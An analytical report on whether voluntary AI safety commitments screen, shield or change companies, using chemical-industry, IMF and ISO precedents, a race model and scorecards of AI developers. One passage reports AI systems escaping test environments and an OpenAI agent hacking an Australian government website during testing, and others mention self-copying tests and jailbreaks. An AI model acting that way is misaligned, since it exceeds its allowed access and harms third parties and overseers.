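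A company that signs a commitment and does nothing is guilty of safety-washing, but its signature makes people less safe only if someone relaxes because of it, such as a customer who stops asking questions or a legislator who drops a bill. Safety-washing is easier to prove than this harm because critics can document a broken promise much more easily than a bill that nobody wrote.

Defenders of voluntary commitments reply that a public promise also gives critics a standard to hold the company to. If a company promises to publish a safety framework and misses the deadline, critics can point to the broken promise instead of only arguing that the company ought to publish one. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly tracks whether companies have kept the Seoul commitments they signed.

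Campaigners used Responsible Care in the same way. In 1998 the US Public Interest Research Group published LaPlante's investigation of the programme, *Trust Us, Don't Track Us*, whose title reversed the industry's own slogan. Academic criticism may also have helped improve the programme. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal government report according to which his research with Lenox played a direct role in the improvement. But the association was already moving towards outside verification when that research appeared, so the critics can't have been the only cause.

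The association introduced optional verification in 1994, five years after the programme began, and Nash reports that only about half of its members had gone through it by July 2000. Membership could therefore have shielded a weak performer for more than ten years before an outsider inspected anything. The checks covered whether a company had a system in place, not how well it worked, and each company decided who could see its results.

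The defenders' reply also holds only for promises specific enough that outsiders can tell when a company breaks them. Anyone could check whether a Seoul signer had published a framework by February 2025, but it would be hard to show that a chemical company had failed at "ongoing reduction" of waste. A company that wanted to hide weak performance by signing would therefore try to keep the wording vague.

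## The view that signing changes what companies do

A public promise may change what a company does even if nobody can fine the company for breaking it. On this view, some companies that were not especially careful before signing become more careful afterwards, because they would lose trust, staff or customers if they broke their promise.

US officials hoped in 2023 that the commitments would change what companies do, but they didn't expect promises to be enough. Jeff Zients, then White House chief of staff, said the administration would ask Congress for the power to "hardwire these actions so they're enduring", according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, promised further "waves of action", according to Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023). A year later, several people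 in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* defended the commitments as a good first step, saying they were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules.

### How a promise could bind

Bad publicity can make a technology company change its product even when it has made no commitment to do so. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) recall that Google adjusted its AI search answers after one of them recommended putting glue in pizza sauce. In their model, developers choose whether to pay for safety, and users can follow news reports that correctly identify a developer as safe or unsafe with probability q.

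Suppose every user follows the reports, which are right with probability q. Each user's business is worth 10 to the developer, and safety costs c. A safe developer expects 10q − c and an unsafe one expects 10(1 − q), so safety is more profitable only if c is below 10(2q − 1). A developer will therefore spend up to 8 on safety if the reports are right 90 percent of the time, but no more than 2 if they are right 60 percent of the time.

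A written promise could make the reports more accurate by giving reporters something definite to check. But once almost every developer is safe, users gain little by paying for careful reporting, so a developer that cuts corners is less likely to lose users.

Employees can see much more than reporters can. In 2024 a whistleblower told the Washington Post that OpenAI had planned the launch party for its GPT-4o model before knowing whether the model was safe. Transformer reports that the company had rushed the internal tests in a week. OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test models before release, so the whistleblower could point to a public commitment, but the complaint came out too late to change those tests. Staff also need to be free to complain. OpenAI's contracts stopped departing employees from disparaging the company until a Vox investigation exposed the clauses, as Correia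 da Fonseca and colleagues note.

A company may keep a promise longer if it makes someone responsible for it. Anthropic published its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitments. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as an "internal forcing function", intended to make staff treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model.

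Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, thinks they had force because a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard that it has publicly linked to safety (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). His main example is stopping users from tricking a model into helping them make chemical or biological weapons. Researchers had to develop filters, engineers had to build them into products, and other staff had to handle customers' complaints about false alarms and make sure that partners selling the model used the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, but the policy gave them a common goal, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved.

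Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models this hard to trick without something like the policy. This is an insider's estimate, but he also helped invent the policy. His account also suggests that a promise can change what a company does without directing its effort to the right place. He is unsure whether the filters deserved so much effort, and he worries that the security work concentrated on protecting model weights at the expense of duller, more general improvements. Staff also disagreed about whether the security standard was supposed to stop employees with authorised access from stealing the weights.

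Companies may also fall short because they don't know how to do better, and signing can give them access to shared methods, for instance through the Frontier Model Forum. This helps less when nobody has a good method. Anthropic had hoped that its capability thresholds would help the industry agree on when a model was dangerous. But once its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, Anthropic could no longer use those tests to show that the risk was low, and passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

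### Governments and currency controls

Some of the best-measured evidence that promises work without formal penalties concerns Article VIII, the IMF rule that von Stein studied. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, had concluded earlier that signing it changed how governments behave. The IMF rarely punishes violations, so Simmons argued that the pressure to comply comes from traders and investors. Signing gives them a clear standard, regular consultations with IMF staff make a government's conduct easier to see, and foreign firms and governments gain grounds to complain.

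Simmons's data covered 133 countries, with an average of about 20 years of observations for each. After allowing for economic conditions, IMF borrowing and the time since a country had last restricted payments, she estimated that a country that hadn't signed had an 87 percent chance of restricting them, compared with 69 percent for an otherwise identical signer. The difference peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country's last restriction, fell to about 2 points after five years, and had almost vanished by the sixth. Simmons thinks signing helps governments through the fragile first years, after which they seldom go back to restrictions anyway.

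Signers still often broke the promise. The Dominican Republic restricted payments in all 31 years of the data. Signers were much more likely to break the promise if other countries in their region had restrictions, even after Simmons accounted for economic pressures. AI companies might similarly find a promise easier to abandon once their rivals have abandoned theirs.

Simmons did not model the unmeasured reasons why some countries sign, writing that it wasn't obvious how to do so. She also cited a reviewer who thought the factors she had measured probably covered the problem. Von Stein challenged this in 2005 and reduced the estimated effect from 27 points to 13. Simmons and Hopkins replied that most of the difference came from other changes to the method. When they removed the correction for selection from von Stein's model, the estimate for countries one year past their last restriction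 rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points. The two studies' different ways of allowing for the passage of time mattered more. Simmons's original model would have given 12.4 points with von Stein's approach to time.

For a more direct comparison, Simmons and Hopkins looked at the 66 signers they could follow from four years before signing to one year after. They matched 42 to 47 of these with a country that had not signed by then but had the same record of restrictions over four years and a similar economy, trade policy and political system. In the year after signing, signers were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the effect might be modest or very large.

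Matching doesn't remove the hidden difference that worried von Stein, a government's belief in open markets. Simmons and Hopkins tried to capture that belief by checking whether a country had opened its capital markets or joined the world trade system, but these are imperfect measures. Still, the exchange makes it hard to argue that signing did nothing. On the smallest estimates that Simmons and Hopkins discuss, a country one year past its last restriction had an 11 percent chance of returning to restrictions if it had signed and 24 percent if it hadn't. They also point out that a treaty can attract mostly serious governments and also make them try harder to keep the promise when it becomes inconvenient.

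Broken promises are easier to detect here than in AI, though, because the IMF publishes data on countries' restrictions and traders notice when they can't get paid.

### Factories that joined an audited standard

ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard that relies more on internal procedures. A factory that joins has to review its environmental practices, assign responsibility for them and plan how to correct problems, but it doesn't have to show that it pollutes less or breaks fewer laws. It can declare its own compliance, though the standard's sponsor strongly encourages outside audits. Setting up the system and having it audited can cost from $25,000 to over $100,000.

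Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, tested whether joining a voluntary certification program improved compliance with US air pollution law. They studied 3,709 facilities, 151 of them certified by December 2001, and measured how many months each spent out of compliance in 2000 and 2001. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for the others, a gap of only about 1 percentage point. But Potoski and Prakash estimate that joining reduced time out of compliance by about 7 points, or 25 days a year.

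The estimated effect is much larger than the observed gap because the facilities that joined seem to have been ones that would otherwise have done worse than the rest. In the earlier equation, an effect of 7 points plus a selection gap of about −6 gives an observed gap of 1. This fits the evidence on who joined. Facilities with middling compliance records were more likely to join than those with perfect records, and facilities that inspectors visited often were also more likely to join.

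Potoski and Prakash's result also depends heavily on how they corrected for selection. They first estimated each facility's chance of joining from its size, location, inspections and compliance record in 1995 and 1996, mostly before the standard existed. They then estimated later compliance, allowing for unmeasured causes much as von Stein did. To separate the two steps, they assumed that a facility's emissions affected whether it joined but didn't otherwise affect its compliance, since US air rules mostly govern equipment and paperwork rather than how much a facility emits. The assumption could fail, because a badly run plant might well emit more and also neglect its paperwork. They report that the result doesn't depend on this assumption, but without it the correction relies on a statistical assumption about how the unmeasured causes are distributed. Some facilities may also have joined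 during the two years studied, so their records could include months before certification.

Potoski and Prakash suspect that the required procedures helped managers who didn't know the rules, and that the audits deterred those who would have ignored the rules, but they have no direct evidence for either. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), they found that members on average also polluted less. Neither result shows that the standard would work alone, because regulators were already enforcing the air pollution laws. Potoski and Prakash don't claim that joining would have helped if those laws had been weaker.

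### A model of an AI race with optional promises

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled promises between AI developers in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In their model, two developers race for a large prize. Working safely is slower and costs a little, while an unsafe developer works s times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains.

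Suppose that s is 1.5, as in most of the paper's examples, and that an unsafe winner has a 60 percent chance of disaster. Count the prize as 1 for a developer that wins alone at the safe speed. The model averages gains over time, so winning 1.5 times as fast makes the prize worth 1.5, and the 40 percent chance of avoiding disaster reduces this to 0.6. If both developers work at the same speed, they share the prize. Ignoring the much smaller income and costs along the way, each developer gets:

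| Developer's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Each developer gains by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but both would do better if both were safe. With s at 1.5, developers tend to take the risk against their common interest when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent (from 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/(3s)). Below that range, both do better by taking the risk, and above it, they tend to choose safety without having promised it.

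Han and colleagues then modelled developers that can promise each other to be safe. The promise counts only if both make it, and a developer that refuses can take risks without punishment. If a developer breaks its promise, its partner can slow it down, but this also slows the partner. In simulations of 100 developers that tend to copy successful strategies, the best strategy in the lower part of the problem range was to keep promises to others that had promised, punish those that broke them, and take risks against everyone else. At higher risks, developers that stayed safe without promising did best. When the risk was low, developers could still refuse to promise and take the risk, whereas punishing all unsafe work sometimes discouraged risks worth taking.

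These results depend on punishment. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers promised safety and then cheated. Punishment by an outside institution had similar effects to punishment by partners, but a smaller penalty did less to discourage unsafe work in the problem range. The model is therefore weak support for promises without penalties. Google can't slow OpenAI down for breaking a Seoul commitment. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation instead, but someone would first have to discover the cheating. In the model, developers always discover it.

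The model also leaves out promises among several companies, where each may wait for another to do the punishing. In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. When Han and colleagues call risk-taking collectively better, they mean better for the developers, without counting harm to anyone else.

The successful strategy of being safe only with others that promise the same resembles positions taken in practice. Karnofsky argues that responsible companies shouldn't slow down alone while others race ahead, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

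### Whether rivals follow

Anthropic also hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which other companies adopted similar safeguards. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), from the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 companies that have published similar frameworks since Anthropic's. If they were following Anthropic, one company's commitment can change what other companies do.

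But governments were also pressing all of these companies. OpenAI and Google had signed the White House commitments two months before Anthropic published its policy, and officials had said more was coming. Frameworks published after Seoul may owe more to the promise made there than to Anthropic's policy. The frameworks may also resemble each other because they draw on the same advice. Karnofsky had worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop and pitch the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Companies might also have been preparing for legislation. California, New York and the EU have since adopted similar requirements.

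The timing helps a little in distinguishing the two explanations. OpenAI's framework is the better evidence for copying because it was published in December 2023, five months before Seoul. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, only days before the summit, so either explanation fits. A framework published just before the February 2025 deadline would be little evidence of Anthropic's influence. The case for copying would be much stronger if a company had published a framework without signing at Seoul, being subject to these laws or talking to METR.

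Companies with similar safety documents may still behave differently. According to Anthropic, some companies have introduced filters much like its own to block help with biological weapons, which is closer to a change in conduct. But the companies' models may have become capable of giving dangerous help at around the same time, which would give each company its own reason to add filters.

Companies may also compete to promise more for reasons other than safety. On the day of the White House announcement, Microsoft's president said the company would go further and support a licensing regime for highly capable models, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). Some experts and smaller competitors feared that such regulation would favour rich companies that had entered the market early.

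If companies copy their rivals' safety commitments, they may also copy decisions to weaken them. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own. If several did so soon afterwards, without a new law or government request to explain it, that would be better evidence that companies follow one another than the spread of the original frameworks is.

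## Which AI companies join the stricter tiers

Companies that join the stricter regimes should have better safety practices than those that stay out if signing identifies careful companies, and worse practices if it mainly shields weak performers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough test. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine leading AI companies up to 3 June 2026 and asked seven outside experts to grade them.

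The experts graded companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. An A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth 0. A company's overall score is the average of the six, and no company earned more than a C+.

| Company | Home | Overall score | Hiroshima report | EU Code | Seoul commitments |
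|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | Filed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | Filed | Signed | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | US (parent company) | 2.01 | Filed | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | None | Refused | Signed |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | None | No public position | Signed |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | None | No public position | Not signed |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | None | Safety chapter only | Signed |
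| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | None | No public position | Not signed |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | None | Signed | Signed |

The three companies that filed Hiroshima reports average 2.32. The four that signed the whole EU Code average 1.82, the seven that signed the Seoul commitments average 1.45, and the two that didn't sign them average 0.67.

In each regime, the companies that joined score higher on average than the rest, as the screening view predicts. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three highest scores and joined all three regimes, so they account for most of the difference. The other Seoul signers (Meta, Z.ai, xAI and Mistral) average 0.80, only slightly more than the two non-signers. Besides those top three, only Mistral signed the whole Code, and it scores lower than every company that didn't.

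The averages also don't rise with strictness. Seoul signers promise not to develop or deploy models whose risks stay too high, while Hiroshima participants mostly promise disclosure, yet the Hiroshima group scores higher. The timing of the work may explain this. A company has to answer the whole Hiroshima questionnaire before the OECD lists it, but the first Seoul signers had about nine months after signing to produce a safety framework. Careful companies already have most of the answers, so the questionnaire takes them less work than it takes careless companies. But Meta has ample resources to fill in a questionnaire, and may have seen little benefit in it.

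### Taking participation out of the scores

Part of the pattern arises because the experts counted joining toward a company's score. Five of the ten indicators under information sharing concern cooperation: filing a Hiroshima report, signing the Code, signing the Seoul commitments, answering the institute's survey, and endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

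The institute published exact overall scores but only letter grades for each area, so any score that excludes information sharing is approximate. Anthropic averaged 2.66 across six areas, for a total of about 15.96. Subtracting 3.3 for its B+ in information sharing leaves 12.66, an average of about 2.5 across the other five.

The safety-framework grades have a similar problem. Four of the companies had published no framework, and the institute reports that it raised their scores in that area only for signing relevant commitments. The last column of the table therefore leaves out both areas.

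| Group | Companies | Overall score | Without information sharing | Without safety frameworks either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed Hiroshima report | 3 | 2.32 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Did not file | 6 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Signed whole EU Code | 4 | 1.82 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Did not sign whole Code | 5 | 0.84 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Signed Seoul commitments | 7 | 1.45 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Did not sign Seoul | 2 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

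The gaps shrink only a little, so the credit for joining doesn't explain them. Companies that join may still score well because they publish more. Much of the risk-assessment grade, for example, depends on what a company discloses about its tests.

The grades for current harms depend less on paperwork. They cover safety benchmark results, privacy protection and responses to serious incidents, among other things. The Seoul signers' letter grades average about 1.3 and the two non-signers' about 1.2, a difference too small to rank the groups. The companies that filed Hiroshima reports still score clearly higher, averaging about 2.2 against 0.8 for the rest.

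This is an imperfect test of the Seoul commitments because they concern severe risks, and a company could guard its most dangerous capabilities well and still do badly on privacy. But xAI and Mistral both signed the commitments and received an F for current harms, so a customer who took the signature as a sign of general care would have been wrong about both.

### How much nine scores can show

With only nine companies, some of these gaps could be luck. Six of the nine are based in G7 countries. If three of those six had filed Hiroshima reports at random, they would have been the three highest scorers of the six one time in 20. For Seoul, six of the 36 possible pairs of non-signers average 0.67 or less, so a gap at least as large as the Seoul one would appear one time in six even if signing were unrelated to care.

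The scores also come from 2026, after all these companies had decided whether to join, so a high score could be a result of joining as well as a reason for it. A proper test of selection would require scores from before May 2024 for Seoul and before July 2025 for the Code.

The institute's last two rankings give little sign that signing the Code made companies more careful. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth without signing the Code, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh after signing its safety chapter. But two companies are too few to show whether signing matters, and both had other reasons to change. The institute notes that companies were publishing fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached, and Meta had to meet those deadlines whether it signed or not.

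A company's willingness to disclose information probably affects both its score and its decision to join. The institute sent all nine companies a survey, and only the five highest scorers answered. Answering the survey therefore tracked scores more closely than signing the Seoul commitments did. But the answers also gave the experts more evidence to grade, and the institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, so a careful but secretive company would look careless.

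The institute's own views may also have affected the scores, because it thinks that AI could cause a catastrophe and it chose what the experts would assess. A company that considers such fears exaggerated will do badly on existential safety even if it protects its users well. But this can't explain why Mistral scored below Meta, because every company outside the top three received an F in that area. The institute also says that the experts had no conflicts of interest, and its staff did not set the grades.

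### Chinese developers

All six American and European companies in the index signed the Seoul commitments, and the two companies that didn't sign are both Chinese. Comparing signers with non-signers therefore mostly means comparing countries. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai signed and scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek didn't sign and scored 0.87 and 0.47. These three scores don't clearly show that the more careful Chinese developers were the ones that signed.

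Chinese companies had fewer regimes to choose from. The institute lists all three as not having filed Hiroshima reports, but notes that none is based in a G7 country. No Chinese developer is listed as signing the Code either, perhaps because companies with little European business gain less from it.

Chinese companies also face more demands at home. Chinese rules require companies to register algorithms with the authorities, pass security assessments before launch and label AI-generated content. Penalties can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service. Some of China's technical standards are officially voluntary, but regulators use them to judge whether a company has obeyed the binding rules. One explains how to carry out the legally required security assessment, so ignoring it is riskier than declining to sign a summit pledge.

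The Future of Life Institute suggests that this system partly explains why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary safety commitments. DeepSeek's absence from the Seoul commitments is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than a refusal by an American company would be. But China's rules don't replace those commitments. As of June 2026, no binding national rule in China explicitly addressed the severe risks of the most advanced models, and none of the three companies had published a safety framework.

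Z.ai's behaviour is especially hard to interpret. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, endorsed the call to ban superintelligence, which no corporate leader at the other eight companies did. Z.ai also signed the Seoul commitments and answered the institute's survey, but the experts criticised it for leaving protection against extreme risks to the government. Zhang may be sincerely worried even though his company has done little to address the danger.

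### Mistral, Meta and xAI

Mistral is the best example of a weak performer that joined anyway. It signed both the Code and the Seoul commitments but received a D- for information sharing and an F in every other area. According to the institute, Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI, which makes it odd that they signed commitments about those risks.

Mistral had a good commercial reason to sign the Code, which makes it easier to show compliance with the AI Act in its home market. Signing the Seoul commitments put it on the same list as much larger American rivals and required almost nothing of it immediately. Both regimes list a company as soon as it signs. Mistral didn't file a report under the Hiroshima process, which requires a company to answer questions before it is listed, although France is a G7 member. A company using commitments as a shield would make the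 same choices, but so would a small company short of staff.

A company can refuse a strict regime without being the least careful, as Meta did with the Code. Meta objected that the Code would hold back innovation and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Kroet reports in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, also warned that the AI Act and the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe, but Google signed. Since the two companies made opposite choices despite similar public objections, we can't infer much from either choice about what they thought of the Code.

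Meta refused to sign the Code even though refusing brings other obligations. According to the European Commission, a company that doesn't sign has to explain how its own measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Meta presumably expected the Code to be a greater burden. A company might also refuse because it expects to break the commitments, in which case refusing is more honest than signing.

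In 2026 Meta signed a separate European code on marking AI-generated content, alongside Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission. It seems to have objected to the particular terms of the general-purpose Code, or to the cost of meeting them, rather than to voluntary commitments in general.

xAI made the opposite choice to what its scores would suggest. It signed the Code's safety chapter and declined the chapters on transparency and copyright, but the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Its safety framework contained risk thresholds, but no procedure connected crossing one to a decision about release. If companies signed only what they were already good at, xAI would hardly have started with safety.

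xAI declined the other two chapters and so avoided the Code's terms on documenting its models and handling copyright, though it still has to satisfy the law on both. The safety chapter may have seemed less demanding than its text suggests, because the European Commission recognised that signers might need time to put all the measures in place and said it would treat those that hadn't finished as acting in good faith. A company could therefore sign first and build the practices later. xAI may not have built them, since its score fell over the following year.

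Low scorers have not been eager to join either. DeepSeek joined none of the three regimes, and xAI joined only one in full. If signing were very attractive to weak performers, we would expect both companies to have signed more.

### Small signers and missing names

Most of the companies that signed the Code are not in the index. Kroet reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, in August 2025. The European Commission listed 28 in mid-April 2026, plus xAI for the safety chapter. By 1 August its list had shrunk to 21, again plus xAI, and the names were the same in September. The list included Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, AI developers such as Cohere and Aleph Alpha, and many less familiar companies.

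Eight names disappeared between April and August: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta was the only new name. At least two of the eight, Accexible and AI Alignment Solutions, had been on the August 2025 list from the European Commission (2025).

The Commission's list includes no reasons for the departures. Signers can withdraw at any time, so some of the eight may have decided the Code was not worth the effort. Others may have closed, or the Commission may have concluded that they didn't provide general-purpose models. The Code is also open to companies that might provide such a model in future, and a company with no model gives up very little by signing.

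Why the eight companies left can affect comparisons of signers with non-signers. If they left because they couldn't keep their promises, the remaining signers would look more careful on average even if none of them had improved, and a researcher who used only the September list would miss this. If the eight never had a relevant model, their departure isn't evidence of how careful any company is, and fewer developers had taken on real obligations than the original count of signers suggested. None of the large developers left, so the nine-company comparison is the same in either case.

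Smaller providers could offer a better test of selection than the famous ones. The safety chapter is meant for the few companies with the most advanced models, but the European Commission lets others sign it if they specify which of their models it will cover. A small company that signed would be accepting safety work that the law doesn't require. If it already had good safety practices, that would fit the screening view well.

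The public list marks xAI as having signed only one chapter. It doesn't show which of the other companies have models that the safety chapter must cover, or which have volunteered models that it doesn't have to cover. Publishing that information would let researchers compare small companies that volunteered with similar ones that didn't.

### Who signed the 2026 Accord

Six executives signed the White House Accord in September 2026, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026): Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI. Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips that AI developers use, is not in the index. The other five companies average 1.78, compared with 0.64 for the four in the index that didn't sign.

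That gap is weaker support for the screening view than it looks. All five American companies in the index signed the Accord, and none of the Chinese or French ones did. The companies split by country because an American president had invited American executives to lunch. Both Anthropic and xAI signed, so signing didn't distinguish careful American developers from careless ones.

Personal contacts also affected who joined. In *‘This is a start’*, Stan (2026) recounts that Huang helped gather support among the lunch guests for the draft Zuckerberg had sent round. Two people familiar with the meeting said that Huang and government officials also helped shape the text. A company's signature is weaker evidence that it cares about safety if it could keep the terms easy.

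The signers had other reasons to want an agreement. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes heavy pressure for regulation after reports of AI systems escaping their test environments. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government website during testing. The White House was also considering making the Accord's terms binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A company that expected binding rules might sign to influence the eventual law, regardless of how careful it was about safety.

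Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch and didn't sign, but Microsoft later signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. Its signers promise shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, while Google and Meta did not. The signers include the two highest scorers in the index and the lowest.

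Microsoft also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles for responsible AI development, which a British nonprofit drafted after a meeting with King Charles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI among the other signers. So Microsoft's absence from the Accord doesn't reflect a general reluctance to make safety promises.

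Anthropic and OpenAI have joined the Hiroshima framework, the Code, the Seoul commitments, the Accord, the Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles. Google has joined all of these except the Paris Call. The three companies with the highest scores also join most often, which is better evidence for the screening view than any single signature. But they are also among the largest and best-known developers, so governments that want new commitments to be taken seriously have good reason to approach them first.

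## How far signers carried out the White House commitments

Signers have had more time to carry out the White House commitments than those of any later regime. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored 16 signers on what they had published about their practices by the end of 2024. These were the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The companies earned an average of 53.3 percent of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent, although both had made essentially the same promises.

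### The first anniversary

In July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review had made a rougher check by asking the first seven signers how they had met each commitment. All but the start-up Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence that companies were sharing information, reporting publicly on their models or rewarding outsiders who reported flaws. The review also found progress on cybersecurity and on guarding against insider threats, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

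Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The commitments were worded loosely enough to allow this. Microsoft and Meta also didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger the commitments name. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

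Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained that outsiders couldn't tell what companies tested for in red-teaming or what they found. Wang and colleagues later had the same problem.

### From eight promises to 30 questions

The commitments don't define what a company has to do to keep them, so Wang and colleagues turned each of 30 phrases from the text into an indicator, a yes-or-no question about what the company had published.

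The seventh commitment shows how much interpretation this required. It commits companies "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Wang and colleagues made each of these phrases a separate indicator and wrote a test for it:

| Phrase | What a company had to show | Signers that earned the point |
|---|---|---|
| Empowering trust and safety teams | A named team with the resources or authority to deal with risks | 2 |
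| Advancing AI safety research | Safety research, or tools for safeguards and safety tests | 12 |
| Advancing privacy | Work on privacy risks from what models generate or from stored user data | 10 |
| Protecting children | Work against child sexual abuse material, for instance with a specialist charity | 11 |

Google earned the first point because its trust and safety team reviews products before launch, and Inflection earned it because its safety team can block malicious users. OpenAI had a board committee on safety and security but earned nothing because it hadn't mentioned a trust and safety team. Another scorer might reasonably have counted the committee.

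For each company, Wang and colleagues collected technical reports, policies and similar documents, and used an AI search tool to find more. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they assessed the one that was the company's flagship at the end of 2024. Two of them independently answered all 480 questions (30 for each of 16 companies) and agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent. All four then settled the other 117 together.

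Two people who each awarded half the points at random would agree about half the time. The actual agreement is well above that, but the scores still depend a good deal on judgement. OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic, out of 30 points, means very little. Its 21-point lead over Apple is much too large to be explained by borderline scoring decisions.

### Which promises had the most evidence

The individual scores in the paper's longer version give these averages for the eight commitments:

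| Commitment | Indicators | Average score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35 |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 | 52 |
| Guarding model weights | 3 | 23 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34 |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92 |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35 |

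Companies scored well on commitments where publishing information also helps sell a product. All 16 described what their models could do, but only five published tests for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

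The overall score gives each indicator equal weight, so public reporting counts more than three times as much as rewarding outsiders who report flaws. If each commitment counted equally, the average would fall from 53 to 49 percent.

### Points for making no images

The 92 percent score for marking AI-generated content is misleading. Eight companies received all four points because their flagship models didn't generate sound or images, so they had nothing to mark. Apple's models did generate images. Apple said it intended to label them, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it had started and gave it zero points. If Apple had offered no image generation, it would have scored 26.7 percent overall instead of 13.3 percent.

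| Company | Signed | Frontier Model Forum member | Points out of 30 | Of which by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 25 | 0 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 24 | 4 |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 23 | 0 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 22 | 0 |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 1 |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 0 |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 16 | 4 |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | 15 | 4 |
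| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 15 | 4 |
| Palantir | September 2023 | No | 14 | 7 |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 13 | 4 |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | 11 | 0 |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 11 | 4 |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | 11 | 4 |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 11 | 0 |
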